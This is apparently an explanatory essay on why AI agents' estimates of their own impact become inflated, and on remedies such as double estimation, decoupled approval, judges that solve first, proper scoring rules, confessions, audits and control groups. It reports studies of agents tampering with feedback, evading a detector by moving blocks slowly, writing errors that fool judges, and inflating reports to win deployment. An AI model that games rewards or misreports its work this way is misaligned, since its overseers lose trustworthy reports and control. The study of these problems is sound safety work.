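Selection can bias an estimate even when there is only one option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change whose true effect is $-e$, measured with a normal error whose standard deviation is $e$. If the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measured effects of accepted changes average about $0.53e$, which is $1.53e$ too high. Measuring accepted changes again would give an average of $-e$ and expose the mistake. The same bias would arise if the reminder agent reported only the campaigns that seemed to work.

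*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used double estimation on a program that searches for better prompts. On a task about toxic language, the best of the candidate prompts seemed to score 0.021 higher than the one the program had returned. The study then picked the best prompt on one half of the test data and scored it on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits with each half used in both roles. The candidates were practically equivalent, although the test could rule out only a loss larger than 0.011. The apparent loss therefore came from picking the best of several noisy scores.

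### When both estimates share an error

Double estimation removes the bias only if the two forecasts' errors are independent. If the errors in the 100-campaign example have a correlation of $\rho$, the second forecast overstates the winner by $1.77\rho$ on average. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the original bias remains.

More forecasts don't necessarily help. Shah and Li calculated what happens when $J$ scores determine the choice and all scores for the same option have a correlation of $\rho$ in their errors. The later score then repeats, on average, this fraction of the error in the average that won:

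$$\frac{J\rho}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the fraction is one half for a single score and about 0.91 for ten. Averaging ten scores removes most of the noise that differs between them, so most of the remaining error is shared. If every campaign has the same error, for instance because all the baselines are 50 vaccinations too low, the ranking doesn't change. Both estimates are then too high by 50, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

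Double DQN, a widely used version of double Q-learning with neural networks, has a similar problem because it takes its second estimate from an older copy of the same network, which makes many of the same errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two estimators on different batches of experience, with each valuing the actions that the other preferred. The estimators were only partly independent, since they shared all but the last layer of the network, but the agent still overestimated less than Double DQN and did better on 47 of 57 Atari games.

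Training two models on separate data doesn't ensure independence either, because the method can be biased. Suppose 60% of patients in a district get vaccinated whether or not they get a reminder. To avoid relying too much on small samples, a model multiplies each observed rate by $n/(n+10)$, where $n$ is the number of patients. Its data include 990 patients with reminders and 20 without. It estimates a rate of 59.4% for the first group and 40% for the second, so it estimates that reminders raise the rate by 19 percentage points when they have no effect. A second model trained the same way on another 1,010 patients will make nearly the same mistake. Both will also seem accurate in ordinary tests, since 98% of the test patients had reminders. An agent that looks for the district with the largest estimated effect will tend to find districts like this one.

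*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) argues that this mistake is common. It identified 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and 53 of them used a model to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. Some used one model to choose a policy and another to evaluate it, but the paper proves that large false gains are still possible if both models are biased. This can happen even when the models are accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, and past decisions were random.

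Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. No assignment in the simulation could improve on chance, yet the usual method estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75% with such methods. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams established gains with a method that doesn't need a model of the missing outcomes, but does require past decisions that included some known randomness.

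### Rating an action the agent did not take

Estimating twice doesn't help if the agent can change both estimates, for example by altering the records that both auditors read. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a way to train an agent whose actions can corrupt any feedback it gets. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the rating, and doesn't reinforce $a$.

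Suppose the reminder agent can send reminders, which the supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the rating the agent receives at that step. The agent starts equally likely to do either.

| Action under evaluation | Average rating if the agent has just taken this action | Average rating if the agent draws its action separately |
|---|---|---|
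| Send reminders | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the button gets the higher rating. With decoupling, the agent still presses the button half the time during training, but it does so whichever action the supervisor is rating. Both averages therefore rise by 5, and the reminders still average 1 point higher than the button.

The general proof uses the same cancellation that made it safe to subtract a running average from the reward. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's rating of action $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the amount added to the rating in the state $s'$ that follows the agent's action. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the average update is

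$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the change in the network's parameters that makes $k$ more likely. Its average over all the actions the policy might draw is zero, so the last term vanishes and the average update is the same as it would be without tampering.

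The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, because some actions may raise only their own rating. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating the button. If the agent presses it with probability $p$, the button's average rating is $10p$, which exceeds the 1 for reminders when $p$ is above 0.1. An agent that starts out pressing the button 50% of the time will therefore learn to press it, while one that starts at 5% will learn not to. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling often works if actions that raise only their own rating are rare to begin with, but they leave the proof to later work.

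The ratings must also be accurate and account for long-term consequences, because the agent maximises only the next rating. This is hard because the supervisor often has to judge an action without seeing its result.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The table gives results for a task in which reaching the largest apple required unlocking a door.

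| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

In the last row, the agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Decoupling reduced tampering to that level, but most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions. Agents trained on approval alone tampered when they happened to pass the blocks, but did not go out of their way to reach them. A second version of decoupled approval, based on Q-learning, reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

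The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that wasn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without being caught in 46% of episodes.

These results come from two runs per method, with ratings from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. The experiment therefore tested whether decoupling prevents tampering when the supervisor is right. Decoupling can't correct a supervisor's wrong baseline, and training will reinforce any plan that the supervisor overrates because of that error.

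### Another model as judge

Many developers replace the agent's own estimate with the verdict of a language model that is given the answer but not the solution. Zhou tested how reliable such judges remain when another model trains on their verdicts.

In the main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and then judged them. Training made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones, and the process ran twice. Neither the judge nor the training had access to the true answers, which Zhou used only to measure accuracy. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low.

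Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on average, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou repeated the training with the true answers as the reward, the acceptance rate stopped diverging from accuracy. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and tidily structured, but contained arithmetic errors.

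An independent judge might catch errors that the model had learned to get past its own evaluation. Zhou gave the same answers to judges from other model families, none of which had been used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
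| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one run, which gave the lowest result for the panel. The panel's average after training was 65% over three runs.

If the three judges had made independent errors, the panel would have accepted about $0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92 \approx 47\%$ of the wrong answers. It accepted 55%, barely less than Llama did alone. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. An answer that looks more plausible is then more likely to pass every judge, and no voting rule in which an extra "yes" can only help will separate plausible wrong answers from correct ones. The proof assumes that this one quality drives all the verdicts, so judges that checked different things could do better.

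Using the other judges' verdicts as the reward didn't solve the problem. When a Qwen model trained on Llama's verdicts, its acceptance rate still ended 0.40 above its accuracy. When one trained on the panel's verdicts, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. The model had learned to write errors that convinced judges in general, since even Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

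### Two limits on how far a judge can be fooled

As with self-grades, the gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. To derive this limit, let $A$ be the accuracy, $T$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The acceptance rate is $AT+(1-A)F$, and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap}=(1-A)F-A(1-T)\le 1-A$$

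This limit helps explain why Zhou found almost no room for inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model's accuracy on it was already 0.89 at the start, and the judge was slightly too strict even after training.

A different limit applies to a judge that solves the problem for itself. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer without any influence from the agent's, and accepts only if the two match exactly. To accept a wrong answer, it must have made the same mistake. It can't do that more often than it makes mistakes of any kind, so

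$$F\le 1-\text{solver accuracy}$$

where solver accuracy is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the agent got wrong. Qwen3-4B solves these school problems with an accuracy of 0.93 when it can reason, so an independent judge of this kind should accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The agent's training can't raise this limit by making its errors more convincing, because the judge's answer doesn't depend on them.

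The limit also gives a test for independence. Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the answer it was shown, and to reject the answer if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, about ten times the limit, so its verdicts must have depended on the answers it was shown despite these instructions.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's. The judge could still see the agent's answer, but could accept it only if the two matched. On a set of 128 problems, the rate of false acceptance fell from 0.719 to 0.012. Hiding the agent's answer gave about the same rate on all 1,319 test problems, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

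This version was also hard to fool when used as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, before or after training. But the model's accuracy didn't noticeably improve. A reward that is hard to fool doesn't necessarily improve a model, and Zhou saw a gain of only 0.03 even when the reward was the true answer itself.

The results with a second model, Gemma-3-12B, were less uniform. Training on its own verdicts caused inflation in three of five runs. When the judge solved the problems first, its reward stayed accurate in all three runs where Zhou tried it, but in one of those the ordinary judge's reward wasn't inflated either. The ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, while the one that solved the problems could write 2,048 and reason before answering. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning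 and not from independence.

The method needs a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems, without any training, by having a small model write 16 solutions to each problem and keeping one that the judge accepted. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter model as judge, the acceptance rate for the chosen solutions was 0.588 higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge wrote its own solution first, this gap grew to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same step reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227, still far from the near-perfect result on school maths.

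In the maths experiment, the judge had an unusual advantage. It was the same model that wrote the answers, but only the judge could reason at length, and it could solve 93% of the problems when it judged by solving them. A developer training a frontier model on problems at the edge of its ability may not have a judge that much better than the model. If the developer had one, it could use the judge's answers as the answer key.

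The proof also requires answers that match exactly, and impact estimates rarely do. An auditor could still write down a baseline before reading the reminder agent's. If the auditor writes 780 and the agent's baseline is 600, the difference needs an explanation, whereas an auditor who had read the 600 first might have found it reasonable. But two honest estimates might differ by 20 or 50, so someone has to set a tolerance, and the agent can then inflate its impact estimate by up to that amount.

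### A calibrated judge

Zhou's results may not hold for every judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that never saw the true answers and found no inflation over 100 training steps.

Their judge was a modified 27-billion-parameter model that gave a probability that an answer was correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated it on 1,024 answers from other models, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 would be correct. For a raw probability $p$, the reward was

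$$r=\sigma\!\left(1.036\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-0.556\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number back into a probability between 0 and 1. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The formula stayed fixed throughout training.

The agent, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to solve competition-style maths problems. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when the reward came from the true answers. With random rewards it reached 72.8%. During training, the average reward from the calibrated judge stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy.

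If a judge is perfectly calibrated on an agent's answers, the average reward equals the accuracy, so the agent can raise its average reward only by raising its accuracy. But calibration on one set of answers doesn't guarantee calibration on another, and training changes the answers. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the model only on the 1,758 problems it had mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. The fixed formula may be part of the reason, because it was fitted to answers of which 36% were correct. It would then tend to give probabilities that are too low where most answers are right and too high where most are wrong, which is the pattern they observed.

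The judge's errors didn't seem to grow even on the hard problems, where it wrongly accepted 9% to 10% of incorrect answers throughout 50 steps of training. With an accuracy of 0.17, the gap could have reached 0.83, so low accuracy evidently doesn't always lead to severe inflation, at least over a short run.

Calibration probably wasn't what prevented inflation, though. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the same training with a more conventional judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Its calibration was about half as good, but its average reward stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy, so it didn't become inflated either. Both judges were about 16 times larger than the model they were training. Zhou's models trained mostly on verdicts from judges of their own size, under conditions that kept the models' answers poor. The calibrated judge was also tested on only one small model, with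 one training run per reward. The result is good evidence that a strong judge can train a weak model for a while without inflating the reward, but it is weak evidence about how a judge no stronger than the agent would perform.

### Estimates that affect trust and deployment

Suppose the reminder agent's reward comes entirely from a reliable external source, and its own estimate has no effect on this season's reward. As Africa and Ting warn, the agent might still inflate that estimate if people act on it.

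Say the agent earns a reward of 100 this season whatever it reports. The clinics will renew its contract with a probability of 0.4 if it reports its true impact, and 0.9 if it reports three times as much. Another season would also earn 100, and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. An honest report is worth

$$100+0.9\times0.4\times100=136$$

and an inflated one is worth $100+0.9\times0.9\times100=181$. The report never enters the reward function, yet inflating it is worth 45. An agent that cares only about the current season gains nothing from the lie.

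The argument therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If training adds up the rewards from both seasons, it can reinforce inflated reports even if the agent doesn't understand why they work. Language models usually receive their reward at the end of an answer or a task, long before anyone decides whether to deploy them, so training on those rewards can't reinforce a report for its effect on deployment. To inflate a report for that purpose, the model would need to have an aim that extends beyond the task and know that its report could serve that aim. Africa and Ting raise this as a possibility for future models that are more aware of their situation. Their own models exploited the grades only when the grades set the reward.

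Inflation can also arise in two ways that need no such awareness. One is selection by the developer. If a developer trains ten equally good versions of an agent and deploys the one that reports the greatest impact, the developer will tend to pick the version that exaggerates most. If later versions start from that one, each round of selection can add to the exaggeration, even though no version was ever rewarded for it.

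A self-grade can also become a reward again through training data, one model generation later. Suppose a model gives half its answers an honest grade of 0.2 and the other half an inflated grade of 1, regardless of quality. The developer keeps the half with the higher grades and trains the next model to imitate those answers, grades included. The next model will then give itself a 1 nearly every time. The developer could weaken this effect by removing the grades before training, but the answers would still have been selected by grade.

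The evidence on whether today's models adjust their estimates for their own benefit is only indirect. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that the open model GPT-OSS-20B gave more confident wrong answers when the prompt praised competence and fewer when it praised caution, though the questions were the same. A model's confidence can therefore depend on what the prompt seems to favour. But the model had nothing to gain from either response, and it may have been imitating the prompt's tone. The flattering self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves* are also inconclusive, since a model could have picked up a favourable view of itself from its training data.

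A better test would change only the consequences of an estimate. Researchers could ask a model for one estimate after telling it that the answer will decide whether it is deployed, and another after telling it that nobody will read the answer, then compare both with its true performance. They could also borrow from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), which had models rate products, such as a medical chatbot, that ran on either the model itself or a rival. The study gave some models false information about their identity, which helps separate a preference for the product from a preference for whatever the model believes itself to be.

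An estimate with no consequences would be useless, since people want impact estimates in order to decide what to fund, trust or deploy. Uesato and colleagues describe a compromise from earlier work on question-answering systems called counterfactual oracles, which are trained only on answers that nobody reads. An agent trained this way couldn't be rewarded for an estimate that had influenced someone. This would not stop a developer from selecting the version with the most flattering estimates, or change an agent that already wanted to be deployed. It also requires a reliable way to score the unread estimates, which for the reminder agent means using campaigns whose true impact someone else has measured.

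## Paying for accuracy and checking the estimate

Leaving an agent's estimate out of its reward removes one reason to inflate the estimate, but gives the agent no reason to make it accurate. A designer who can measure the result afterwards can instead reward the agent according to how close its estimate came.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an agent reports a probability $q$ that its work will succeed, and the outcome $o$ is later 1 for success or 0 for failure. The obvious penalty, the distance $|q-o|$ between the two, can encourage the agent to claim certainty. If it believes its chance of success is 0.6, it expects to lose $0.6(1-q)+0.4q=0.6-0.2q$, which is smallest when $q$ is 1.

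Squaring the distance fixes this. The Brier score is $(q-o)^2$, and an agent that loses this amount and believes its chance of success is $p$ expects a reward of

$$-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The report affects only the first term, so the best report is $q=p$. At $p=0.6$, the expected score is −0.24 for an honest report, −0.25 for a report of 0.5 and −0.40 for a report of 1. A scoring rule is called proper if no report has a higher expected score than the reporter's true belief.

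The same rule works for quantities. If the agent is penalized by the squared difference between its reported impact and the measured impact, its best report is the average measurement it expects. Random error in the measurement doesn't change this, because it lowers the expected reward by the same amount whatever the agent reports. But bias shifts the best report, because the score rewards the agent for predicting the measurement. If the measured baseline is 50 too low, the best report is 50 too high. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge at first accepted 72% of the answers, although only about 20% were correct. A model given a Brier score against those verdicts would have done best, on average, with a confidence of 0.72.

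The penalty is also weak close to the truth. Suppose people trust the agent more when it reports a higher number, and this trust is worth $b$ to the agent per unit of $q$. The agent then maximises $bq-(q-p)^2$, and its best report is $p+b/2$. With $b=0.2$, an agent whose honest estimate is 0.6 will report 0.7. Multiplying the penalty by ten would cut the exaggeration from 0.1 to 0.01, but no finite multiplier would remove it.

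### When the agent also controls the outcome

An agent that forecasts its own success can choose to fail, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. If the agent reports honestly and is rewarded only for accuracy, its expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability of success. This is zero both when success is certain and when failure is certain, and negative for real work with a 60% chance of succeeding. An agent could therefore write nonsense, report a confidence of 0 and get the highest possible reward.

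Adding 1 for success removes the trap. The expected reward for an honest agent becomes

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which rises with $p$. At $p=0.6$ it is 0.36, and a false claim of certainty would lower it to 0.20. The table compares this with accuracy alone and with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which charges $-\ln q$ after a success and $-\ln(1-q)$ after a failure.

| Probability of success | Brier score alone | Success plus Brier score | Success plus logarithmic score |
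|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an agent with a 60% chance of success still does better by failing on purpose. A larger bonus for success would make trying worthwhile at lower chances of success, but wouldn't remove the problem on very hard tasks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove that combining a bonus for success with any bounded proper rule works if the bonus is large enough. For the Brier score, a bonus of $\lambda$ gives an expected reward of $p^2-(1-\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so if $\lambda$ is below 1, an agent with $p$ less than $1-\lambda$ does better by failing on purpose.

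Even with a bonus of 1, the reward favours predictable work. Suppose one method solves any problem with probability 0.6. Another solves only 55% of problems, but the agent can tell in advance which ones. The reward averages 0.36 for the first method and 0.55 for the second, so training would favour the method that solves fewer problems. Some users would also want the second method, because they would know which answers to discard.

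An agent that estimates its own impact can do nothing and correctly report an impact of zero, which is equivalent to failing deliberately. Adding the measured impact to the reward helps only if the designer also scales the error penalty correctly. Suppose a project's impact averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Impact minus squared error averages $100-400=-300$, so the agent still does better by doing nothing and scoring 0. The designer would have to multiply the squared error by less than 0.25 to make the project worthwhile for the agent.

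### Calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with the combined reward. The model reasoned about a question, gave an answer, analysed its own uncertainty and stated a confidence. As in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, the model's stated number affected its reward, but here a high number helped only if the model's answer matched the true one.

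Each question in one training set of 20,000 required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model therefore had to recognise when it lacked the information to answer. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
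|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to state the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered the calibration error by more than 90% compared with ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to think about uncertainty, since the same instruction lowered the ordinary model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

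The second model, a separate estimator, did nearly as well as the combined reward, and on maths problems both had an error of 0.10. An agent can therefore give an accurate estimate of its own work if it is trained against true answers, and a separate estimator trained on the same answers is only slightly less accurate. The true answers seem to matter more than who makes the estimate.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

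### Confessions

A model's account of what it did is sometimes easier to judge than the quality of its work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model first answers a user and then, on request, writes a report about that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

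Suppose a model earns 1 by cheating on a test, instead of the 0 it would get for failing honestly, and can earn another 1 from an honesty judge by fully confessing. If it lost the reward for cheating when it confessed, its total would be 1, and denial would be at least as good because it would earn 1 plus the chance of fooling the judge. If the model keeps the reward for cheating, confession brings the total to 2, and denial can't do better. In a later post that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare this second arrangement to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and also lets them keep the proceeds.

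OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

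In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which scored higher while becoming less accurate. Its confessions became more honest over the same training, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because a truthful account with evidence is easier to write than a consistent false one. This may be why the result differs from Zhou's, where training on a judge's verdicts produced more convincing errors. Zhou's model couldn't solve most of the problems under those conditions, so a correct answer wasn't easier to produce than a convincing wrong one.

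That explanation also suggests that confessions can correct only some errors in impact estimates. OpenAI found that most of the violations confessions missed occurred when the model was confused about its instructions or didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent that tried ten comparison years and kept the most flattering one could confess this, because it knows what it did, but it wouldn't confess to using a wrong baseline that it believed was right.

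The method also leaves the reward for cheating in place, and OpenAI presents it as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. The experiments were small. A developer who discarded the models that confessed most would also be selecting for concealment again. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training changes the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work and could make that work worse. Its alternative puts honest reporting in a small set of added parameters, which stay switched off while the model does its main task.

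### When an audit deters inflation

Measuring every outcome is expensive, so a designer may check only some reports. Consider an agent that receives its own grade as its reward and would honestly earn $q$. An auditor checks each report with probability $a$. If the auditor finds an inflated grade, the agent loses the reward and pays a penalty $F$. Claiming a perfect 1 then earns, on average,

$$(1-a)\times1-aF=1-a(1+F)$$

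Inflating pays if this exceeds $q$, which happens when

$$a<\frac{1-q}{1+F}$$

An agent that earns 0.2 for honest work will inflate its estimates unless the auditor checks at least 80% of reports when there is no penalty for inflating, 40% when the penalty is 1, or 10% when the penalty is 7.

The condition assumes that the auditor recognises every inflated report. If the auditor recognises only a fraction $d$, the left side becomes $ad$. At $d=0.05$, even an auditor who checks every report needs a penalty of more than 15 to deter the agent whose honest work earns 0.2. If the auditor also wrongly accuses 5% of honest reports, a penalty of 15 leaves the honest agent with an average of $0.2-0.05\times15.2=-0.56$ and the liar with $1-0.05\times16=0.2$. Raising the penalty can't help an auditor who accuses honest and inflated reports equally often. An auditor of baselines may be in this position,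 because an inflated baseline can look as reasonable as a correct one.

### Measuring the baseline

For an audit of impact to work, someone other than the agent has to measure what happens without it. The standard method is a randomised control group:

1. Before the work starts, an evaluator lists the people or places that could receive it, and decides what to count and when.
2. The evaluator divides the list at random.
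3. The agent works with one group and leaves the other alone.
4. The evaluator counts the outcomes in both groups in the same way and subtracts.

Random division makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Deciding in advance what to count stops the evaluator from adjusting the method to fit the agent's claim. Similarly, Zhou's judge became harder to fool when it had to write its own answer first.

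The result is unbiased but can be noisy. With 1,000 people in each group, and success rates of 70% with the agent and 60% without, the measured impact is 100 successes, give or take about 40. If the true impact were only 10, chance would dominate the measurement with groups of this size. Measuring that smaller impact with the same relative precision would require about a hundred times as many people.

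An evaluator can save money by setting aside a control group for every project but counting outcomes in only a random tenth of the projects, chosen after the agent has filed its reports. The agent then can't limit its honest estimates to the projects that will be checked. It could still harm the control group to look better by comparison, so the evaluator should also keep secret who is in that group.

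### Payments for reported vaccinations

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, ran a programme that paid governments extra for each child vaccinated. Critics suspected that this encouraged governments and health workers to overreport vaccinations. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* checked the programme's apparent success against household surveys, in which interviewers ask families directly. In eligible countries, the share of children with the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose by an estimated 8.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 14. Measles vaccination rose by 11.2 points.

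The families had no payment at stake, so this is good evidence that vaccination really increased. The official figures could still be too high. If coverage rises by 8 points and a government reports a rise of 15, the programme has worked, but the report overstates the increase by 7 points.

Surveys are an imperfect check on the official numbers too. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists survey estimates from seven countries of the share of one-year-olds who had received all three doses of this vaccine. In Nigeria, the figure was 68% in a 2010 survey and 45% in a different survey in 2011. Nearly all of the difference came from children without a written record. Families' recollections accounted for 43 points in 2010 and 18 in 2011, while vaccination cards accounted for 25 and 26. A government that reported 68% for 2011 might have been inflating its figure by 23 points,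 or it might have been relying on the 2010 survey.

### Baselines for forest carbon credits

Unlike vaccination payments, which reward a count, forest carbon credits reward a difference from a baseline. Until recently, the projects that sold the credits also produced the baselines. A project protects an area of forest and predicts how much of it would otherwise disappear. If less disappears, the project can sell one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it has kept out of the air, so predicting more destruction lets it sell more credits.

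*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 project sites in six countries. Nobody had assigned the sites at random, so the researchers built a comparison for each one from unprotected areas, weighted so that their combined deforestation matched the site's before the project began. They then tracked deforestation in both. Six sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their comparisons.

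For the 18 projects with enough public data, the predicted baselines implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. Using the comparison areas as the baseline would have justified only 5.5 million, about 6% of that. West and colleagues give three possible reasons: honest but poor predictions, baselines that stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation. Their data can't show which reasons apply, but a buyer loses equally from all three.

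In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. One of them belonged to an advisory group at Verra, which certifies the projects, but their objections are specific enough to assess separately from that affiliation.

Mitchard and colleagues argued that many comparison areas were unsuitable. One rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo had four comparison areas, three of them in savanna. When they removed a single filter from the method, the result for seven sites reversed. They also found two calculation errors, one of which was using the number of credits projects had predicted instead of the smaller number they received. Correcting both errors raised the justified share of credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which they agreed was still far from 100%.

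Their objection to the satellite data could matter more. Suppose the data detect a fraction $R_d$ of real deforestation and wrongly mark a fraction $R_f$ of intact forest as cleared. If these rates are the same in both areas, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $R_d-R_f$. The rates were 0.83 and 0.002 for wet tropical forest, so the data would understate a project's effect there by 17%. For drier parts of Africa they were 0.19 and 0.08, which would raise the understatement to 89%. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) adds that the sample covered only a fraction of its 93 registered projects.

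In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), Swinfield, Williams and colleagues combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and found that 36 had reduced deforestation, a much better record than the 2023 study suggested. But the 44 projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The average ratio for a single project was 4.1, so the largest claims were generally among the most exaggerated.

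Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about satellites. In the project areas, an independent map showed more deforestation than the projects' own maps, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. This weakens the objection without settling it, because they used a different map from the one Mitchard and colleagues had criticised and couldn't make the same comparison in the projects' reference areas. West is also a co-author, and the six evaluations include his earlier work. Another of the six, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covered 52 projects. Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* reported that about a fifth of those projects met their targets.

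The inflation seems to have come largely from the choice of reference areas and prediction models, which can inflate an estimate without anyone falsifying a measurement. One Peruvian project compared its forest with land just outside its boundary. That land took about 14 hours to reach on average, compared with 25 for the project, and was 78% forested, compared with 95%. People clear accessible forest first, so the comparison led to a prediction of more clearing than the project was likely to face.

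Swinfield and colleagues consider it critical, but not sufficient, that people without a financial interest make the assessment. An independent assessor who predicts deforestation ten years ahead can still be badly wrong, so they want credits to depend on what happens in comparison areas during the project. In *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) also favour measuring after the event, but they concede that the results depend on the analyst's choices and that no single method is definitive. The 2023 study noted that someone could deliberately degrade the comparison areas.

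### Who assigns and pays the auditor

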